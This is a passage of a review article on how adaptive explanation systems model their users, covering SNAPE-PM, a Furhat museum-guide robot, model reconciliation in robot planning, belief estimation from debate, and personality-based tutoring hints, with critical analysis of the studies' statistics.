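The fifth user, Luna, changed her behaviour every 30 steps. She could be attentive or inattentive, and quick or slow to understand. When she was attentive and went from quick to slow, the estimate of her expertise dropped rapidly. When she was inattentive and went from slow to quick, the estimate rose very slowly. It recovered fast once she gave plenty of feedback again.

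The published probabilities explain why. Multiplying the chance that Luna reacts by the chance that her reaction is positive gives the share of messages that receive positive feedback:

| | Quick to understand | Slow to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 63% | 27% |
| Inattentive | 21% | 9% |

Over 30 steps, an attentive Luna gives about 19 positive reactions when she is quick and 8 when she is slow. An inattentive Luna gives about 6 when quick and 3 when slow, a much smaller difference. A worse problem is that Luna gives less positive feedback when she is quick and inattentive than when she is slow and attentive. A program that estimates expertise from the amount of positive feedback will tend to rank these two the wrong way round, however long it observes her.

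Dividing positive feedback by all feedback would avoid this mistake. The ratio is 70% for a quick Luna and 30% for a slow one, whether or not she is attentive. But Luna is invented, and the earlier study found no link between expertise and negative feedback in real users, so the ratio might work less well with people. Asking users about their experience would be simpler, and one question about how often they play board games might be more informative than dozens of smileys. SNAPE-PM can't ask such a question, and it can't use the information if a user volunteers it, because it only handles typed questions. Its designers name both abilities as future work, along with handling remarks such as "Slow down, I think I lost you", which would be strong evidence of high load.

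### How little people tell a machine

The simulated users were far more talkative than real people listening to an earlier agent. In small studies, listeners gave that agent substantive feedback with a frequency of 0 to 0.1, compared with 0 to about 0.6 when another person was explaining. Neville and Hermione were set to give substantive feedback at 0.4 of all steps, and even Ron, the least talkative, was at the top of the range for people listening to the agent. Positive feedback to that agent was also fairly rare.

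This affects the four estimates unequally. A rate of 0.1 over 146 messages means about 15 typed questions, and most users would type fewer. The program gets direct evidence of cognitive load only when the user types a question. Otherwise, its estimate of load depends on the previous value and on expertise. Storing both load and expertise in the user model then gives the program little more information than storing one of them.

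The figures come from the first user study in this line of work, *A Study on the Benefits and Drawbacks of Adaptivity in AI-generated Explanations* (Robrecht, Rothgänger and Kopp, 2023). It compared an agent that adapted throughout the explanation with a statically adaptive version and one that didn't adapt. According to Robrecht-Hilbig and colleagues, both kinds of adaptation improved general understanding of the game, but only continuous adaptation significantly improved deep understanding. The continuously adaptive agent had a coarser record of the user's knowledge and two further features, which it estimated independently of each other. The study did not show which parts of the user model were responsible for the improvement.

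### Three versions and 199 people

The 2026 experiment addressed this by removing parts of the model. Each of the 199 participants, recruited online in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, received one of three explanations of Quarto.

- **Fixed.** The program stated each fact once, in plain words. Users could only read.
- **Knowledge only.** Users could click smileys and ask questions. The program updated its record of what they had understood, but kept expertise and cooperativeness at 0.75 and cognitive load and attentiveness at 0.5 for everyone.
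- **Full model.** The program updated all four estimates as well.

The adaptive versions reminded users to react if they had been silent for five messages. After the explanation, all participants responded to 32 items about the rules and about what to do in particular game situations, and received separate scores for general and deep understanding. In a pilot, the team had noticed that some participants seemed to be using language models to fill in such studies, so they added checks for this, one of which asked for the colour in which a word was written.

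| | Fixed | Knowledge only | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of turns | 80 | 147 | 146 |
| General understanding, compared with fixed | | t = 1.86, p = .194 | t = 2.64, p = .028 |
| Deep understanding, compared with fixed | | t = 1.77, p = .238 | t = 2.55, p = .036 |

Only the full model did significantly better than the fixed explanation. The team concludes that a broader user model helps, and that the full version explained more effectively and efficiently than the one that tracks only knowledge. The data do not support the second conclusion, because the two adaptive versions did not differ significantly in understanding and their explanations were equally long. The full model combined several facts in one message slightly more often, in 6.5% of turns instead of 5.7%, but that is only about one extra such message per explanation.

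With about 66 people in each group, the t values correspond to an advantage in general understanding of roughly 0.46 standard deviations for the full model and 0.32 for the knowledge-only version. Only the first is statistically significant, but they differ by only about 0.14. Reliably detecting a difference that small would take around 800 people per group. The four estimates may well have helped a little, but this study was too small to show whether they did.

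Even a clear difference between the adaptive versions would have been hard to interpret, because the knowledge-only version still assumed an expertise of 0.75 for every user. That value is well above the switching point, so according to the formulas this version favored comparisons with other games even for people who never play any. A version that estimates expertise could beat it merely because 0.75 was a bad guess for many participants. Using the participants' actual average expertise instead would have made the test harder.

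The advantage over the fixed explanation has several possible causes. At five to eight seconds per message, the fixed version lasted between 7 and 11 minutes and the adaptive ones between 12 and 20, not counting pauses for typing. Users of the adaptive versions also received repetitions, examples and comparisons, could ask questions, and had to do something every few messages to avoid a reminder. Any of these differences might improve understanding without a user model. An experiment could test this by showing each person in a control group an explanation the program had produced for somebody else and letting them ask questions about it. Length and content would then match, and only the fit to the individual would differ.

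Robrecht-Hilbig and colleagues also do not report checking the program's estimates of what users understood. They could have compared the level of understanding recorded for each fact with the user's answers about that fact, as tutoring researchers do. Without this comparison, it is unclear whether the estimates were good but the program made only modest use of them, or whether the estimates were poor. They do say that both adaptive versions tended to be cautious in judging what users had understood, and so sometimes explained too much or too little.

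### Control, consistency and questions left waiting

Participants also rated their explanation on 13 points. They felt much more in control with either adaptive version than with the fixed one, and found both more adaptive but less consistent (p ≤ .003 for all these differences). The full model also scored lower than the fixed version for relevance (p = .03) and structure (p = .046), but with 13 ratings to compare, one or two results at this level could easily be chance. If the lower relevance is real, one of the program's ways of deepening a fact could be the cause, since it may involve telling a puzzled user that the pieces are made of wood.

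Users of the full model scored higher on the test, but their satisfaction and their ratings of their own understanding did not differ from those of other users. Earlier studies were similarly mixed. *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (2024) cites some evidence that interactive explanations can improve understanding but lower efficiency and satisfaction because they take longer. It also cites research in which adaptive explanations did not consistently beat fixed ones.

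The lower consistency may be partly due to questions the program put off. In several conversations, it correctly identified what the user was asking and then explained something else. This happened only when the answer was complex and the user had grasped few or none of its prerequisites. A human teacher might make the same choice, but would normally say "I'll come to that in a moment". SNAPE-PM didn't, so the user couldn't tell that it had registered the question.

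The published rewards allow the program to answer a question late or not at all, because an answer has a reward of 0 whenever it comes and the formulas don't penalise leaving a question unanswered. But questions are the best evidence the program gets, and its only way to find out what a user wants to know. It gets very few of them, and a user who receives no answer may conclude that typing is pointless.

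The team plans to have the program recognise when a choice will surprise the user and give a short reason for it. This work is part of TRR 318's Project A01, which is now adding a *self-model* to the partner model. The self-model includes the explainer's current role in the conversation. The project is also studying when explainers put such information into words.

### A robot in front of a painting

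Axelsson and Skantze (2023), in *Do You Follow?*, built a system that detects more natural reactions to an explanation than smileys. A robot head called Furhat stands next to a reproduction of a painting and talks about it like a museum guide, while sensors pick up the user's speech, gaze and head movements. A classifier labels the reaction as positive, negative or neutral. As in SNAPE-PM, a knowledge graph holds the facts and records how the user received each one, but the system does not separately estimate expertise or load.

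After a negative reaction, the robot speaks more slowly and puts fewer facts into its next sentence. It also changes how it refers to things. One of the paintings shows the Duke of Anjou, who commanded the French army. Once a visitor has accepted that fact, the robot can call him "the commander of the French Army" when it gives his date of birth. If the visitor then shakes their head, the robot drops this description and explains again who he was.

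If the robot can't detect a reaction, it looks at the visitor and says something like "Did you get that?" If there is still no clear reaction, it assumes that the visitor hasn't understood, whereas ILEX assumed that the visitor had. The robot's rule is safer if visitors are often lost, but it treats anyone who listens quietly as confused.

Each of 43 participants heard one adaptive presentation and one static one, in which the robot treated any reaction, or the lack of one, as positive. Both lasted up to four minutes. This comparison is cleaner than the one between SNAPE-PM and its fixed version, because the adaptive robot couldn't gain an advantage by talking for twice as long. On seven-point scales, participants rated the adaptive robot more human-like (2.9 against 2.5) and more flexible (2.9 against 2.4), but no more competent. 60% preferred the adaptive robot and 37% the static one. Participants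 knew in advance which was which, and this may have influenced their ratings.

After the adaptive presentation, people did better on three general questions, such as the name of the painter, and worse on two about details. Axelsson and Skantze suggest that the adaptive robot kept repeating basic information because it used that information to refer to things. It may also have put too many facts into one sentence for people to remember the details. An earlier version of the robot (Axelsson and Skantze, 2019) had also engaged people more but had not affected what they remembered.

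Knowing that the robot would respond to them did not make participants more expressive. The classifier detected positive signals 12.9% of the time with the adaptive robot and 12.3% with the static one, and negative signals about 6% of the time with both. So designers can't count on getting more signals from users by telling them that the system will adapt.

Prompting for a reaction can also stress or distract the listener. The robot prompted participants fewer than two times per presentation on average, yet several said afterwards that the adaptive version had stressed them. One said that being asked whether he had understood made him forget the sentence he had just heard.

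## A robot that explains its plan by correcting what the user believes

SNAPE-PM records how well a user has understood each fact, but it cannot represent a false belief. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that develops programs to work out sequences of actions, have designed a user model that can. Their robot keeps two full descriptions of its task, the one it plans with and the one it assumes the user has in mind. If the user would have expected a different plan, the robot corrects the second description until its own plan is the best one under that description too. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) introduced this method, and *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2021) extended it and tested it on people.

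### Why the robot tucks its arm

Both papers use the example of Fetch, a mobile robot that can topple if it moves with its arm outstretched. To take a block somewhere, Fetch picks it up, tucks its arm, moves, and puts the block down. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso, which must be low before the robot moves. A user who knows none of this expects Fetch to pick up the block, move, and put it down, so the tucking looks like a wasted step.

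The two descriptions are *planning models*. A planning model states how things are at the start, what the robot has to achieve, and which actions it can take. Each action has a cost, effects, and preconditions, which must be true before the robot can perform it. Fetch's own planning model contains three facts that are missing from the user model:

- **A:** Moving requires a tucked arm.
- **B:** Moving requires a lowered torso.
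- **C:** Tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

Let R be the robot's planning model, U the user model, and π the robot's plan, which is the cheapest possible in R. Let cost(π, M) be what the plan costs according to a model M (infinite if the plan would fail there), and best(M) the cost of the cheapest plan in M. An explanation is a set of corrections E such that

cost(π, U + E) = best(U + E).

Every correction must bring U closer to R. This rule stops the robot from persuading the user with falsehoods, though the robot can still leave out true facts.

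Sreedharan and colleagues describe the user model as "just a copy of the agent's own decision making problem", though they don't suppose that people think in planning code. The copy includes the goal the user attributes to the robot, but not what the user wants to do with the explanation.

### Which corrections are enough

Three differences give eight possible sets of corrections. The table shows what each set would lead the user to expect between picking up the block and putting it down, if every action costs 1.

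| Corrections | Best plan according to the user | Is "tuck, move" as good? |
|---|---|---|
| None | move | No, tucking looks unnecessary |
| A | tuck, move | Yes |
| B | crouch, move | No, the torso would still be up |
| C | move | No, tucking looks unnecessary |
| A and B | tuck, crouch, move | No, the torso would still be up |
| A and C | tuck, move | Yes |
| B and C | tuck, move or crouch, move | Yes, equally good |
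| A, B and C | tuck, move | Yes |

The smallest set of corrections that works is A alone, which makes it the *minimally complete explanation*. But if the user later reads that the torso must be low (B), the plan she had accepted will look faulty to her. A *minimally monotonic explanation* is the smallest set that no further true correction can undo. Two sets qualify here, A with C and B with C.

Chakraborti and colleagues give B and C as their example. This pair meets the definition but omits the fact that the arm has to be tucked. The user accepts the plan only because tucking has no higher action cost than crouching. If she steers the robot herself the next day, she may make it crouch and then drive it with the arm out, the kind of mistake that left one Fetch with a fractured head. A and C would have been safer. The definition treats the two pairs as equally good because it requires only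 that the user accept this plan. To prefer the safer pair, the robot would need a record of the user's own goal.

### Searching through beliefs

To find a minimally complete explanation, the program starts from the user model and tries single corrections, then pairs, and so on, until the robot's plan is the best available. It first tries corrections that concern actions in the robot's plan or in the plan the user expects. To find a minimally monotonic explanation, it starts from the robot's own model and removes facts as long as the plan stays optimal. The facts it can't remove go in the explanation. In the example, it can remove A or B, but not both, and it can't remove C.

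Checking each set of corrections takes the most time, because the program has to find the best plan in the corrected model every time. In tests with a block-stacking problem, the search took between 2 and 19 seconds when the two models had three differences, and between 48 seconds and almost two hours when they had ten. *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations* shows that finding a minimal explanation is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which computer scientists generally believe is harder than NP-complete. The program has to search for a set of corrections, and within that search it has to check that no other plan is better than the robot's.

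How many corrections the robot can leave out depends on the task. In rover planning problems, one or two corrections out of ten were enough. In delivery problems with five differences, the user needed four or all five corrected.

### Maps of a damaged building

The user studies replaced Fetch with a robot that explores a building after a disaster while a commander outside follows its progress on an old map. Rubble has blocked some corridors, and new openings have appeared. The commander therefore has false beliefs about the building as well as gaps in knowledge, so a correction may remove a belief rather than add one.

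In the first study, 22 people played the robot and explained 12 plans each by marking changes on the commander's map. Twelve participants only had to show that the plan worked and was the best one, and they mostly marked every difference. The other ten were also told to use as little information as possible, and they mostly marked a minimal set. Sreedharan and colleagues had expected people to leave out irrelevant details without being told to. The maps were small and nobody was in a hurry, so the participants had little reason to be selective.

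In the second study, 27 people played the commander. They saw a plan on each of 12 maps and had to judge whether it was the best possible or just workable. They gained 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. People who asked usually went on to judge correctly. But the analysis of these judgments leaves out everyone who didn't ask. The study also had no group that was simply shown the robot's map, which could have been done without a user model.

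The requests themselves are more informative. In theory, people should ask for an explanation whenever the robot's plan is not the best on their own map, and never otherwise. Participants asked about 60% of the time when the plan was not the best on their map, and about a third of the time when it was. Some of the extra requests were sensible, because participants knew that the robot's map might differ from theirs. A right answer also earned 70 points more than a wrong one, so an explanation made up for the points lost by asking if it raised the chance of being right by about 7 percentage points. The missing requests are a bigger problem for the theory. Sreedharan and colleagues attribute them mostly to people's limited ability to work out the best route. Because the researchers had drawn the participants' maps, the user model was exactly right about what each person had been shown, but it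 still predicted only moderately well when someone would want an explanation.

A robot can also avoid explaining by doing what the user expects. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation – An Empirical Study* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), an earlier report on the same experiments, compares this approach with explaining an optimal plan. The robot's optimal plans cost 5.5 on average and needed 2.5 corrections. Plans that matched the commander's expectations needed no corrections but cost 16, and a compromise cost 8.5 with one correction.

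### When the robot is unsure what the user believes

Outside an experiment, the robot isn't given a copy of the user's map. It can instead keep several candidate user models and look for an explanation that works for all of them. Suppose Fetch is certain that the user doesn't know A or C, but can't tell whether she knows B. Correction A is enough only if she doesn't know B, while A and C together work either way.

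With k uncertain facts there are 2ᵏ candidate models, but Sreedharan and colleagues show that the program needs to check only the two extremes. In the most permissive model, actions have the fewest preconditions and the most useful effects. In the most restrictive, they have the most preconditions and the fewest useful effects. If the robot's plan works in the restrictive model and no plan is better in the permissive one, it is the best plan in every model in between. With 16 candidates, checking only the extremes cut the average time from 936 seconds to 292. The same method can produce one explanation for several listeners who believe different things.

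Fetch could instead ask the user whether she knows that the torso must be low, then give her A if she doesn't and C if she does. That takes one question and one correction, so it is no shorter than telling her A and C straight away. In the published tests, the version that asks used more questions and corrections in total than the version that doesn't in 19 of 30 problems, and fewer in only 4. But with asking, the user hears less of what she already knows, and the robot can keep her answers for next time.

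### Users who think in less detail

Some users have no false beliefs but understand the task in less detail than the robot does. *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) describes how to infer a user's level of detail from the alternative plan they propose. For example, a Mars rover plans to return to its lander and recharge before it samples a rock, and the operator asks why it doesn't go straight to the rock. An operator who knew about the rover's energy needs wouldn't have suggested this, so the rover can rule out every user model in which going straight to the rock would fail.

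Several candidate models of what the operator knows remain, from fairly detailed to very vague. The rover looks for a fact that rules out the suggestion even in the vaguest model, because that fact also rules it out in the more detailed ones. The rover therefore doesn't have to find out exactly what the operator knows. Here, the single fact that sampling requires a battery charge above 75% is enough.

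In a demonstration with groceries, a robot put away some items but left a jar of sugar for a person to put away. A novice who asked why was told that the robot couldn't reach the high shelf, while an expert who proposed a particular grip was told that the robot's hand would hit the table. These explanations differ in much the same way as TAILOR's descriptions, but here the evidence of expertise comes from the user's question. The method assumes that the user's beliefs are incomplete but never wrong, so it wouldn't cover the commander with the outdated map. The tests measured computing time and explanation length, but didn't check whether anyone understood the explanations.

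*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) uses the same kind of question without estimating what the user believes. It turns her suggestion into a constraint, so the rover would make a new plan with no stop at the lander and she could compare it with the original. This is close to a fixed explanation that people can ask questions about. The new plan shows her what her suggestion would lead to, but it may not show which of her beliefs was mistaken.

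### Learning beliefs from an argument

*On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation* (2020) extends the method beyond planning. It replaces the two planning models with two sets of logical statements and looks for the fewest statements the user must accept for a given conclusion to follow from her beliefs. The user model can then come from any discussion in which people give reasons.

Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh (2025), in *Does Your AI Agent Get You?*, estimate what a user believes from a debate between the user and an AI system. Their method, Persona, assigns a probability to each possible combination of beliefs. When either side makes an argument, the user's confidence in that argument determines the total probability of the combinations in which its premises hold. In one example, eight combinations start at 0.125 each. The system makes an argument whose premises hold in two of them,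 and the user's confidence translates into a total probability of 0.67 for that pair. Those two rise to about 0.335 each, and the other six fall to 0.055 each. The user then counters with an argument whose premises hold in two of the six, with a total probability of 0.9. These two rise to 0.45 each, and the first two drop to 0.04 each.

Here the latest statement of confidence in an argument replaces the old estimate, whereas in knowledge tracing each answer adds to the evidence from earlier ones. Replacing the estimate is reasonable when people report their own opinions, but one careless rating can override several careful ones.

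People also use confidence scales differently, so Persona fits two numbers to each user. The first, s, is the confidence the user states in an argument that seems as likely to be right as wrong. The second, r, is how far the user's ratings depart from a straight line. A stated confidence σ above s becomes the probability

p = ½ + ½ × ((σ − s) / (1 − s))^(1/r).

With s = 0.5 and r = 1.5, a stated confidence of 0.6 becomes the 0.67 in the example.

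Tang and colleagues recruited 200 people for the experiment and kept data from 184. An AI assistant argued about whether a fictional venue suited a company event. In each of up to five rounds, participants rated their confidence in the assistant's argument, chose one of three counterarguments, and ranked four possible views of the venue. Persona used the earlier rounds to predict the next ranking.

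Persona predicted better than two older methods in every round tested (p ≤ .006). It also did better than a simple version that takes stated confidence at face value in rounds two to four (p = .047, .003 and .047), but not in round five (p = .43). These tests were one-sided, and with two-sided tests the advantage over the simple version would be significant only in round three. In estimating how strongly people believed particular arguments, Persona and the simple version did not differ significantly (p = .57), and both clearly beat an older method. The dialogue evidently contains useful evidence about beliefs, but adjusting for how each person uses the confidence scale adds little.

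The experiment was also easier than real use would be. Participants chose from prepared arguments, whereas a real system would first have to translate ordinary language into logic, as Kass and Finin did by hand for GUMAC. Fitting s and r required repeated rankings that few users would provide voluntarily. The experiment also doesn't show that the learned beliefs improve explanations, because Tang and colleagues leave using them to choose what to say for future work.

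Other researchers have tried to do without an explicit user model. In *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (2019), Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues train a program to predict which pieces of information would clear up a user's confusion. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) argues that a robot helping someone at home can't expect that person to spell out everything they believe. The robot instead gives the user's question and its own records to a language model, which predicts where the user's understanding differs from the robot's. This is far more practical, but without a separate model of the user's beliefs to plan with, the robot can't compute whether a correction is enough to make its plan look best to the user.

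### What people do with a correction

Even with a second model, the guarantee holds only if the user ends up believing exactly U + E. *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to this in three experiments with 62, 60 and 60 people. Participants read everyday statements, for example that worried people find it hard to concentrate, and then learned of a case that didn't fit. In the second experiment they were also given an explanation, for example that some people have good ways of coping with worry. In 86% of the classifiable answers, people changed a general rule instead of just the fact about the particular case.

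The third experiment gives a clearer measure because it replaced the rules with statements about separate cases. In two types of problem, changing one statement would have removed the contradiction, but people changed 2.1 and 2.9 on average. In the third type, at most two changes were necessary, but people made an average of 3.8. The extra changes may be reasonable, because if coping skills explain one exception, they are a reason to doubt the other cases too.

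Fetch's user could do the same. Told that the arm must be tucked (A), she may correctly guess that the torso must also be low (B), since both help with balance. But the plan looks faulty to her once she believes both A and B. A monotonic explanation protects against this because her guess is true, but it wouldn't help if she wrongly concluded that the arm must be tucked before the robot picks anything up.

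The other assumption is that the user can find the best plan in her own model. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest relaxing it by letting the user accept any plan within a set margin of the best. That would account for people who settle for a decent route, but not for those who overlook a particular shortcut. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) questions whether explanations need optimal plans. In hybrid systems, which combine separate actions with continuously changing quantities such as battery charge, there is no general procedure for finding the optimal plan.

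A robot can check both assumptions by asking the user what she expects it to do on its next trip. If she says "move", the correction didn't register. If she says "tuck, crouch, move", she believes A and B and still needs C. If she says "tuck, move", she accepts the robot's plan, but her answer reveals less about what she believes because it fits four rows of the table.

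## Tutoring hints matched to personality, and whether traits belong in a user model

The user models described so far record what people know, believe or are doing at the moment. Some researchers want to add personality, because two people with the same knowledge may differ in whether they will read an explanation. Cristina Conati's group at the University of British Columbia has tested this idea on a tutoring program that explains its own hints. The work focuses on *need for cognition* (a person's inclination to take on effortful thinking) and *conscientiousness* (self-control and care in planning and carrying out tasks).

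### How the tutor decides to give a hint

The program, called the ACSP applet, teaches an algorithm for constraint satisfaction problems. In these problems, each variable has a set of possible values, and constraints limit which values can go together. For example, if A and B can each be 1, 2 or 3, and A must be smaller than B, the algorithm removes 3 from A's values and 1 from B's. Students explore the algorithm on a diagram, where they can pick a constraint to apply, advance in small steps, run all the steps at once, or reset the problem.

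*Toward Personalized XAI* (Conati, Barral and colleagues, 2019) describes how the tutor judges whether a student needs help. The developers started with records of 110 students who had used the program without hints. A clustering algorithm divided them into two groups that behaved differently and learned different amounts, and a second algorithm found rules that describe each group. For example, students who learned more tended to pause after picking a constraint, while those who learned less pressed Reset often. Each rule has a weight that reflects how well it separates the groups.

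After every action, the tutor gives the student a score for each group:

score = weight of the group's rules that the student matches / weight of all the group's rules.

One student scores 0/376 = 0 for the higher-learning group and 432/1383 = 0.31 for the lower-learning group, so the tutor predicts that this student will learn little. It then ranks possible hints by the weights of their rules. "Use Reset less" gets 98, "use automatic solving less" gets 87, and "pause after small steps" gets 18, so the student receives the hint about Reset. If the student hasn't followed it after 40 actions, the tutor can repeat it with stronger guidance, such as highlighting part of the screen.

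A button on the hint, "Why am I delivered this hint?", opens the first of six pages that explain the tutor's own user model. Three pages explain why the student got the hint, why the tutor predicts low learning, and where the rules come from. The other three show how the tutor calculated the scores, chose the hint and ranked it.

### Eleven traits, three effects

Conati's group recruited 72 students and measured 11 traits and abilities, including need for cognition, five broad personality traits, curiosity and reading proficiency. The tutor gave no hints to 25 students because it classified them as learning well. The other 47 received hints, and 30 of them could also open explanations while 17 could not. The comparison between these two groups excludes six of the 30 who never opened an explanation.

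The explanations made no measurable difference to learning overall. From pre-test to post-test, students with explanations achieved 49% of their possible improvement, and students without achieved 45% (p = .7). Students who had opened explanations rated the hints as more helpful, trusted them more and were keener to have them again. But leaving out the six students who opened none probably exaggerates the difference in ratings. One of them had not found the hint useful, and another didn't need it to finish the task. Students with similar opinions remained in the group without explanations and would have lowered its ratings.

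Three of the 11 characteristics had a significant effect.

| Characteristic | Finding | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Need for cognition | Students with higher scores looked at the explanations for longer | p = .008; 28% of the variation in looking time |
| Conscientiousness | Less conscientious students learned more with explanations, more conscientious students learned more without | p = .035; 11% of the otherwise unexplained variation in learning |
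| Reading proficiency | Explanations made the hints less confusing for good readers and more confusing for weaker ones | p = .0016 |

Conati and colleagues suggest that conscientious students follow hints without being given a reason, while others need one. The evidence for this is weak, because the analysis corrects for the number of outcomes tested but not the number of traits. If none of the 11 traits changed the effect of explanations on learning, there would still be about a 43% chance that at least one appeared to. The result for reading is stronger, but it is one of 99 tests, each pairing a trait with a rating. If those tests were independent, chance alone would produce at least one result this strong about 15% of the time.

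### Opening the explanation automatically

*Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* (Bahel, Sriram and Conati, 2024) describes a version of the tutor adapted for students low in both need for cognition and conscientiousness. The first study suggested that such students would benefit from the explanations but tend to ignore them. The adapted version kept the content of the explanations the same but opened the first page next to the hint. If students tried to close it within 27 seconds, a box appeared with reasons to read it and asked whether they still wanted to close it.

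All 39 participants scored below the median on both traits. Three received no hints, which left 20 with the adapted version and 16 with the original.

| | Adapted | Original |
|---|---|---|
| Students who went beyond the first page | 14 of 20 | 3 of 16 |
| Average time looking at explanations, per hint | 34.1 s | 6.6 s |
| Average share of the possible improvement made | 70% | 20% |

Most of the effect seems to have come from opening the page automatically. Only ten students saw the warning box, and seven of them dismissed it. Four of those seven had already spent more than 27 seconds on an earlier explanation, and parts of the text stay the same from hint to hint. A record of what each student had read, like the one ILEX kept for museum visitors, would have spared those four the warning.

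The difference in learning is 2.88 standard deviations, which is almost too large to believe. It means that a randomly chosen student with the adapted version would outperform a randomly chosen student with the original about 98% of the time. Bahel and colleagues also report that students who looked at explanations for longer learned more (r = .5), but they calculated this across both groups together. The group with the adapted version looked longer and learned more, so the correlation would appear even if looking made no difference within either group. Two students with the original version looked at the explanations for an exceptionally long time, and both learned very little.

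Even if the improvement is real, it may have nothing to do with personality. The experiment included no students with high scores on the two traits, who might have benefited just as much. Of the nine students who never opened the original explanations, three hadn't noticed the button, a problem that a better design could fix for everyone.

Research on music recommendations also suggests that how easily users can see explanations matters more than their need for cognition. Conati, Verbert and colleagues, in *Personalized XAI for AI-driven Personalization*, describe an experiment in which 71 people made playlists with and without explanations of the recommended songs. Users had to open the explanations themselves, and those low in need for cognition were more confident in the playlists they made with explanations. In a follow-up study where the explanations were always visible, the effect of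 need for cognition disappeared.

### Is personalisation a rabbit hole?

Nimmo and colleagues drew a more sceptical conclusion from their study of 149 people checking toxicity labels. Participants had 20 minutes to check up to 100 comments. For each comment, a bar chart showed how much the ten most important words had contributed to the label, and participants could correct both the weights and the label. The study measured engagement, trust, how well people thought they understood the system and, with a 15-point test, how well they actually understood it.

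Age had the clearest effect. With personality held constant, people scored about 1.1 points lower on the test for every 20 years of age. They also scored about half a point lower for each extra point of openness on a seven-point scale. The researchers suspect this strange result comes from their short personality test, which measures openness poorly. Age and the five personality traits together explained only 11% of the variation in test scores. Gender, experience with AI and the other four traits did not reliably predict any of the four outcomes in the regressions. Few participants had much experience with AI, so the result for experience is not very informative.

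Nimmo and colleagues conclude that lay users may be more alike than different, and that researchers should first study larger differences, such as those between data scientists, regulators and the public. But their experiment gave everyone the same kind of explanation, so it could show who understood that kind best, but not whether some people would have done better with another. The researchers say they don't know what design would help older users.

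### When a trait is worth storing

A trait is useful for choosing explanations only if it changes which explanation works best. Suppose a system can give a short or a detailed explanation, and for each of three traits, half of its users score low. The table shows invented average test scores out of 100.

| | Low scorers, short | Low scorers, detailed | High scorers, short | High scorers, detailed |
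|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait A | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| Trait B | 50 | 70 | 72 | 75 |
| Trait C | 70 | 60 | 60 | 70 |

People who score low and high on trait A differ by 20 points in performance, but the detailed explanation is better for both groups, so the trait doesn't help the system choose an explanation. Trait B shows an *interaction* (the effect of the explanation depends on the trait), because detail adds 20 points for low scorers and 3 for high scorers. The detailed explanation is still better for everyone, although high scorers might prefer to lose 3 points and save the reading time. Only trait C changes which explanation is better. Giving everyone the same explanation produces an average of 65, whichever one is used, and matching it to the trait produces 70.

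In general, the value of knowing a trait t when choosing an explanation e is

Σₜ P(t) maxₑ S(e, t) − maxₑ Σₜ P(t) S(e, t),

where P(t) is the share of users with that value of the trait and S(e, t) is their average score with that explanation. The first term is the result of choosing the best explanation for each group, and the second is the result of choosing the best single explanation for everyone. The difference is 0 for traits A and B and 5 for trait C.

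An experiment that gave everyone the short explanation would find differences of 20, 22 and 10 points between low and high scorers, so trait C would look the least important of the three. To find its real value, researchers have to give both explanations to both low and high scorers. With the same number of participants, the estimate of an interaction has twice the standard error of a comparison between two explanations, so detecting an effect of the same size takes four times as many people.

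### A possible crossover in loan and hiring decisions

Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, found a pattern like trait C when they combined data from 242 people who had judged loan or job applications with advice from an AI system. Some participants saw how much each feature of the application had counted, while others saw a more general summary of how the system decides, such as a set of rules. Cau and Spano measured how often people copied the system's answer in 133 decisions where it was wrong and reported low confidence.

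| | General summary | Features of this application |
|---|---|---|
| Low need for cognition | 28% | 11% |
| High need for cognition | 17% | 24% |

The interaction is barely significant (p = .041). Cau and Spano suggest that people who enjoy thinking used the details to convince themselves of the wrong answer. If the two groups are equally large, explaining the features to everyone leads to 17.5% copying, and matching the explanation to the trait lowers this to 14%. The 14% assumes that the system classifies everyone's need for cognition correctly. At 67% accuracy, copying rises to 18%, slightly worse than with the single explanation. Accuracy has to be about 71% for matching to do as well as the single explanation.

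Another experiment, *Examining Interactions Between User Characteristics and Explanation Modalities on Inducing Complementarity* (2025), had people guess geographical locations with AI's help. Openness and experience affected which form of explanation best helped people and AI together outperform either alone. These studies support the finding by Conati's group that traits can change an explanation's effect. However, each found an effect of a different trait on a different outcome, and designers can't rely on any of these effects until someone replicates it.

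### Neuroticism, extroversion and anxiety about AI

In a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, *User-specific explanations of AI systems attuned to psychological profiles*, Chambers (2023) built a program that chooses explanations by adding up points for the user's traits and the decision being explained. Neuroticism and introversion add 2 points each, and anxiety about AI adds 1. Their opposites subtract the same amounts, and people in the middle on a trait get 0 for it. An unwelcome decision adds 3 points and a welcome one subtracts 3, while an important decision adds 1 and an unimportant one subtracts 1. As the total rises, the program moves from no explanation to a picture, then to a chart of the most influential factors, and finally to a written explanation.

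In the experiment, 42 students read eight scenarios, such as an application for a business loan, and marked every explanation they would accept. Chambers paired students with similar personalities and compared the program's choice for one with a random choice for the other. In 102 comparisons only the program's choice was acceptable, and in 71 only the random one was.

Random choice is a weak baseline. The program chose an acceptable explanation in 176 of 336 cases (52%), whereas always giving the written explanation would have succeeded in at least 244 (73%) without any information about the user. In the overall ranking, 39 of the 42 students put the written explanation first. The program's advantage over chance may not come from personality, since its points also depend on the decision.

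Alves, Jannach and Soares de Souza varied the wording of explanations instead of their type. They had a language model explain music recommendations in styles typical of different personalities. Users tended to prefer some styles, such as the one typical of low neuroticism. If most people prefer that style, a system can use it for everyone.

### The cost of finding out

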